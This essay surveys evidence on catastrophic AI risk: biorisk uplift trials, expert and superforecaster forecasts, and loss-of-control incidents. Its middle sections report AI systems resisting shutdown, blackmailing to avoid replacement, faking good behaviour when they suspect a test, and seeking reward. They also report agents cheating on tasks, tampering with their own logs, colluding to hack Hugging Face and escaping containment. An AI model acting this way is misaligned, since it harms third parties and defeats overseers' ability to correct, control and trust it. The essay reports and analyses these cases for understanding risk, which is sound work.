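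By the same arithmetic, a null result can quickly go out of date. If a later model, or a machine, raises the last stage from 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises from 7% to 36%, even if nothing else improves. The models the participants used were already more than a year old by the end of 2026, and today's are far more capable. People are also getting better at using them. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

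The trial could also overstate the risk. Participants were given a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to get without being noticed, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Even if a repeat of the trial found a large effect, it would show only that AI had removed one of several obstacles.

### What experts think it does to the risk of an epidemic

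Turning such findings into a probability of disaster takes judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts in 2025 from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

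In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). Waiting for evidence would not be a practical way to refute the higher estimate, since it would take nearly 200 years without an epidemic to rule out a yearly risk of 1.5% at the 95% level.

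Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so on a test that the institute arranged. In the laboratory trial, the same generation of models hardly helped beginners, despite doing so well on the test. That counts against concluding that the risk has been 1.5% since 2025, and the experts probably gave too much weight to a test score.

The institute's next survey supports this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

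When they learned the result, most of those who answered a second time either lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 or left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.) If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate would be 0.7%. That is only about double the initial 0.3%, despite the fivefold rise in the success rate, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. Respondents also disagreed enormously. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

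The experts in the 2025 study were more hopeful about safeguards. They thought two measures together would cut the risk from 1.5% to about 0.4%, close to where it started. Developers would keep the most capable models off public download sites and make their filters hard to get round, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to check their orders and customers. The DNA checks would work whichever model a would-be attacker had used, and would also stop some who had used none.

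## Evidence of loss of control from tests and incidents

Loss of control requires only a system with aims that nobody intended and people who fail to control it, unlike a biological attack, which requires somebody who wants to carry it out. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence for this fear the most limited of all, but there is much more evidence now.

The weakest evidence of loss of control comes from tests in which researchers invent a situation and see what a model does, because the researchers also create the incentive to misbehave. Studies of how models change during training are stronger evidence, since they can show where bad behaviour comes from. The strongest evidence comes from incidents in which models reached other people's computers, although few have been detected and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

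### Tests in invented situations

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The same year, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave each model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Several leading models usually blackmailed the executive.

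Anthropic also tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Some of this apparently big improvement is probably real. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

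Suppose the model in Anthropic's sandbox test also suspected a test in 96% of scenarios. Its low overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would then be compatible with a rate anywhere from zero to about 78% when it suspected nothing. The rate would be 78% (3.1 ÷ 4) if all the misbehaviour came from the 4% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing. It would be zero if the model misbehaved only when it suspected a test, perhaps because it treated the scenario as a puzzle in which using the stray password was the expected move. A high overall rate can also mislead. If an equally suspicious model scored 39%, at least 35 of those percentage points would have come from scenarios in which it suspected a test, and it might behave much better in real use.

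Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. Suspicion of being tested seems to have made this model's results look better than they should. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control which of the two the model wrote.

The 96% figure is also easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then decide that it isn't. And if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often in its ordinary work, its behaviour in tests would still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether it does, because that requires access to many real conversations.

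Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. For Mythos 5.1, the previous version, Anthropic found certain kinds of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour but weaker evidence against deception, because a sufficiently capable model would also hide it from the monitors.

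### What models learn from their graders

During training, a grader, often another program, scores a model's work, and these scores are the rewards that shape the model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever it predicts will score well looks exactly like one that does what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test for whether a model is seeking reward. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of o3, taken from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced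 coding tasks in which it had to break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader, but not because it had become more obedient in general. In separate coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also used documents that set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, and the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run.

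The late version already broke its promise almost 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They made it mostly honest by persuading it that honesty would score well. That would be reassuring if graders always noticed dishonesty, but no company has such graders.

One limit of the experiment is that these versions never had the safety training OpenAI gives its released models. Højmark and colleagues also show examples of models recognising this kind of test and choosing the answer they thought the testers wanted. Instilling the beliefs through training rather than stating them in the instructions should make that harder, but may not rule it out.

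If the result holds for released models, the tests described above are less reliable. A model that behaves well to score well with a grader will probably pass an alignment test, because the people running the test are also graders. It could then behave differently when nobody is grading or when the grader is easy to fool.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to please a grader, and they had misunderstood what it wanted.

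OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test, without many of the safeguards on its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

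Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents had obtained the right answer by cheating. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they searched for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company, even in their own test.

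Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions to hide the cheating. METR found successful tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. Other agents refused to take part. At least one agent expressed doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to.

The agents caused real but limited harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some private data, and copied private test data to a public page. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI reported in August that the events had not affected its customers' data. A month later, Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

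OpenAI was slow to notice. The main attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after which it began stopping the runs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on the test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

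### Other escapes and OpenAI's pause

This was the worst of several incidents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes agents that posted 18,000 messages, including test answers, to a German website over six weeks. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had reached outside systems, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

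On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training got limited access to the internet and used it to reach a public chatbot.

| Incident | Known harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Thousands of unwanted posts | The administrator deleted pages, and OpenAI later acknowledged the incident |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Dozens of servers breached, credentials and some private data taken | OpenAI stopped the runs after an alarm on 19 July |
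| Claude models in outside tests | Unauthorised access to three organisations, and a malicious package in a public software library | Anthropic told the organisations, two of which had noticed nothing |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | None reported | An alarm sounded within 15 minutes, and staff received it within another three |

OpenAI cut its response time from eight days in July to less than 20 minutes in September, a big improvement. Its containment improved much less. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the upgrades made after July proved insufficient. According to 北京商报, the model escaped even though its training penalised this sort of escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. If so, that is more worrying than the visit to a chatbot, because a reliable way to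 stop a system is the main protection against losing control of it.

OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). At the end of September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

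OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and set its strongest models to attack the new defences. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models still found routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for the company to find these holes than for a model in training to find them, but the results suggest there will be more. A central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

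The European Commission is examining the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies questions in October and was still assessing their replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during internal testing, which is when all of these escapes happened.

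### The ape-language comparison

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams of researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, though she may just have been naming the water and the bird. The researcher Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made, a finding from which ape-language research never really recovered.

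Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on AI "scheming" is making the same mistakes. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they argue that it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models as "wanting" or "pretending" without a clear theory of what those words mean for a machine. They also object to scenarios that lead the model towards the bad behaviour.

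The blackmail test is easy to criticize because it puts evidence of an affair and news of the model's imminent replacement in the same inbox, and a model trained on thrillers can predict what comes next. The test shows that a model is capable of blackmail in a situation built to produce it, but not how often a model would do this in an office or that the model has a stable wish to survive.

The critique has less force against Højmark and colleagues. They compare opposite beliefs, earlier and later versions of the model, and authorities other than the grader. They also define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, so a reader can accept the finding without deciding whether the model "wants" anything. This is close to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. (The paper also prints some startling passages of the models' reasoning, but it labels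 them as cherry-picked.)

Sceptics can also argue that the Hugging Face incident was a badly secured experiment and that talk of a "swarm" misrepresents it. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks and left its usual safeguards off. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

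Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that people always expected misalignment to look like an AI "only doing what it was told." The machine in the paperclip story also does what it is told. The reply seems right about this incident, since OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack a test program and certainly did not want them to hack another company. But the paperclip machine goes on to take over the world, and it would be circular to use the story as evidence that a real AI would do the same.

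Hugging Face had to deal with stolen credentials whether or not "swarm" is a fair word for the agents. The choice of description matters more for predicting what comes next. People who think of the agents as a secret society will expect them to plan for the future, while people who think of them as programs stuck on impossible questions will expect the trouble to stop when the questions do. METR's findings fit the second description better, though not perfectly, since OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group.

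METR's account has weaknesses too. Its investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

### What the tests had missed

Nobody scripted these incidents, so a leading scenario can't explain them as it can the blackmail. They also complicate the worry about models that recognise tests, because they show that a model may misbehave even when it knows it is being evaluated. The agents at Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and some even recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they attacked a real company anyway.

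At Hugging Face, agents also divided up the work, shared discoveries and picked up goals from one another, and METR found that they achieved things none of them could have done alone. Most safety tests cover one model at a time, so they could miss this behavior even if repeated thousands of times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that tests before deployment also missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The failures appeared during limited use by OpenAI's own staff, and the company paused access.

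A laboratory test can't show how people will respond. One OpenAI team saw the warning signs in May, but the right people did not understand them until July. Two organisations did not know that Claude had been inside their systems. These are ordinary human failures, like those found in most reports on industrial accidents, and they matter to any estimate of whether people could correct a more dangerous system.

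We can't infer much from these incidents about how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work, such as bookkeeping. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs come to about one in 47,000. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents that found the message board joined the attack, but most of the agents that found it had already started looking for ways to cheat.

### How close this comes to a catastrophe

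The general argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems developing aims that nobody intended, gathering resources to pursue them, and then resisting correction. There is now good evidence for the first step but poor evidence for the last.

Models pursue goals that their developers did not intend, in real systems as well as in tests. This had been predicted for many years, and people who called it science fiction were wrong. While pursuing a test score, the agents at Hugging Face also spent a few days collecting passwords and access that would be useful for almost any purpose, as Carlsmith and others had said a capable planner would.

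No public evidence shows that any of these systems successfully resisted correction. All of the agents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so stopping the run stopped the agent. According to a September rumour, the escaped agents had left instructions around the internet for copying themselves. 北京商报 traces the rumour to a television interview in which the American politician Andrew Yang passed on the opinion of an unnamed laboratory head, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI did show that such instructions can spread from one AI agent to another, but only in a simulation.

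The damage was also tiny compared with the thresholds people use for catastrophe, such as the more than $1 trillion in Carlsmith's argument. The Hugging Face attack was a serious security breach of a kind that human hackers cause regularly.

These incidents still differ from ordinary hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the July attack might have met OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" risk, which involves a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with only a general goal from a human. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at that point until it has suitable safeguards. It paused some training in August and again in September, at considerable cost, which is some evidence that companies will correct problems they see. However, the September escape happened after the first round of repairs, which suggests that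 such corrections may not work very well.

Fears of loss of control therefore look less exaggerated than they did a year ago, but the incidents are stronger evidence of the risk of accidents than of extinction. Further escapes that do real damage now seem likely, because companies keep giving more capable agents harder tasks and keep discovering holes in their containment. A permanent loss of control would require an agent to keep working after its developer had tried to shut it down. An agent that kept itself running for even a week on computers its developer did not control would be a much worse sign than anything that happened in 2026.

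## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a handful of incidents, so both sides quote forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 was about 3% among experts, which people who are worried can cite, and 0.38% among superforecasters, which people who are not worried can cite. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, so we can check how accurate both groups were on those.

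### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then discussed them in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

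The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. A "catastrophe" here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | about 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and few people changed their minds. (A news story, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, gives 3% as the tournament's estimate, but it was only the experts' median.)

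The experts may not be a fair sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a leading cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

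The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An institute employee expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

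### Why debate hardly moved anyone

The format may partly explain why participants held to their views. They complained afterwards about slow comment threads and teams full of anonymous usernames, and one said feedback often took more than a week to arrive. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

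The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people survive but have permanently lost power to machines would not count.

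Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the problem. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

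The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

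That surprisingly small figure follows from how evidence works. A forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to today's estimate. A sceptic might put the risk at 1% and see a 20% chance that some alarming ability will appear. The sceptic would then raise the estimate to 3.4% if it appears and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't, which averages to 1% (0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4%). Even after more than tripling on bad news, the estimate would be far below 20%.

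Sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The escapes of 2026 are at least partly such demonstrations, although the developers could always have switched off the agents involved. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views have changed.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Many sceptics also found their own low numbers worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

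### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
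| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were clearly further off. This weakens any argument that uses their record to dismiss fears about AI.

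Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had also expected more change in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

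Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also notes that participants did far better than educated members of the public.

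### Why the scores favour neither camp

The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every danger the institute examined, so short-term accuracy gives no reason to favor the forecasters who were worried about extinction or those who were not.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the follow-up study shows why this doesn't mean they underestimated the danger too. An estimate of catastrophe can be split into the chance that powerful AI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. If each group's medians are treated as one person's views, the second chance is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and about 23% for the worried group (20% ÷ 0.88). If rapid progress made the sceptics certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all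 of the disagreement is about the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which scores on mathematics exams don't measure.

Faster progress could still raise the second number, if only by leaving more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Sceptics who were counting on a gap of centuries between powerful AI and machines running the world probably have more reason to worry than they did in 2023, though how much more is a matter of judgement.

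Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement either, because no one will be left to score the forecasts if humanity goes extinct, and their scores will barely differ if it survives. Forecasters commonly score a prediction by squaring the error, so if humanity survives, a 3% forecast of extinction will get a penalty of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast a penalty of about 0.00001. Both are negligible next to the penalty for being moderately wrong about an ordinary question.

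### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects forecasts far more often than the tournament did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first surveys, which began in June 2025. The panel is broader than the tournament's group, with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

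Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent. Several times since then, events have moved faster than the panel predicted.

The median expert surveyed in late 2025 predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

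In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey ended.

The panel had also given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026.

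Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same order of accuracy as in the tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted in six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd says his own forecasts underestimated progress.

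Specialised AI forecasters have been no better than humans at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have erred consistently, and it would be reasonable to correct for that. It would be much less reasonable to apply the same correction to forecasts of harm, because whether a dangerous AI leads to a catastrophe depends a lot on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's well-regarded 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would become agents, but its predictions about politics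 and culture mostly did not.

### The risks the panel sees

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about harm directly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, the reverse of the tournament's result on extinction. The two results are consistent because 50 deaths is a very low threshold, which a single plane crash could meet. Panelists most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall probability of about 16% by that date (0.62 × 0.25).

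The institute asked for estimates, under different scenarios, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
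|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but the increase is more than twelvefold for the next few years. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress.

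Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of humanity, a hope Carlsmith also considered.

### How many deaths that implies

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a catastrophe on this scale would kill at least 830 million. Multiplying that number by the probabilities for 2030 gives the minimum number of expected deaths.

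- Slow progress: 830 million × 0.0008 ≈ 660,000
- Rapid progress: 830 million × 0.01 = 8.3 million

The second figure averages about 1.8 million a year over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, more than the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year.

These are minimums because the catastrophe could kill far more than 10%. Another problem is that an expected value requires an average, and the institute reports medians. Suppose five experts give 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.08%, but their average is about 2.2%, nearly 28 times as high. When a few people are very worried and most are not, as is usually the case with AI, medians give much lower expected deaths than averages. Choosing the median mostly ignores the very worried few, which isn't necessarily wrong, since they may be mistaken.

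The difference between the scenarios, about 7.6 million expected deaths, doesn't measure what slowing AI down would achieve because, as Alexander points out, a conditional forecast is different from a causal one. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments are weak, and that world would be more dangerous however fast AI advanced.

The panel also forecast benefits in its next survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If that gap opened steadily from 2030, rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths by 2050. The extra risk of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress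 is four percentage points, which comes to at least 33 million expected deaths.

On these figures the risk outweighs the benefit, but the three diseases cause only about 4% of deaths worldwide. The same experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress, and ten more years of life for most people would be an enormous gain. Someone who trusts the panel could therefore argue for either rapid or slow progress, depending on how much worse they think it is for a large part of humanity to die at once than for the same number of people to die of ordinary illness.

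### Cybercrime as an early test

Most of these forecasts will take decades to check, but the cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner because the FBI publishes every year the total losses reported to it. The total for 2025 was $20.9 billion.

| Median expert's forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

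Experts thus expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if progress is rapid. Many of them blamed deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

Even the higher forecast looks low. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate they would reach about $86 billion in 2031, well above the median for rapid progress, though the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. They may have good reasons to expect growth in losses to slow. But trend lines did at least as well as individual forecasters in the tournament, so the experts need to explain why this trend will change. If the FBI reports losses much above $25 billion for 2026, that would be an early sign that the experts were too optimistic, although it wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

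### Slow or rapid?

To choose a row in these tables, readers can use the detailed scenario descriptions that the institute published with the first survey. Late 2026 fits neither of the two extreme scenarios very well.

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. AI is already well past that level in mathematics, four years early, and METR's time horizons suggest the same is true in software. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human programmer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cancer cures independently. No AI in late 2026 fully matches that description, and robots are far from matching skilled people at physical work.

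Comparisons with the *AI 2027* scenario, which is faster still, depend heavily on the measure used. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They are grading their own predictions, but 75% is high for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. Naam found a much larger gap using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The task lengths in the original scenario are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

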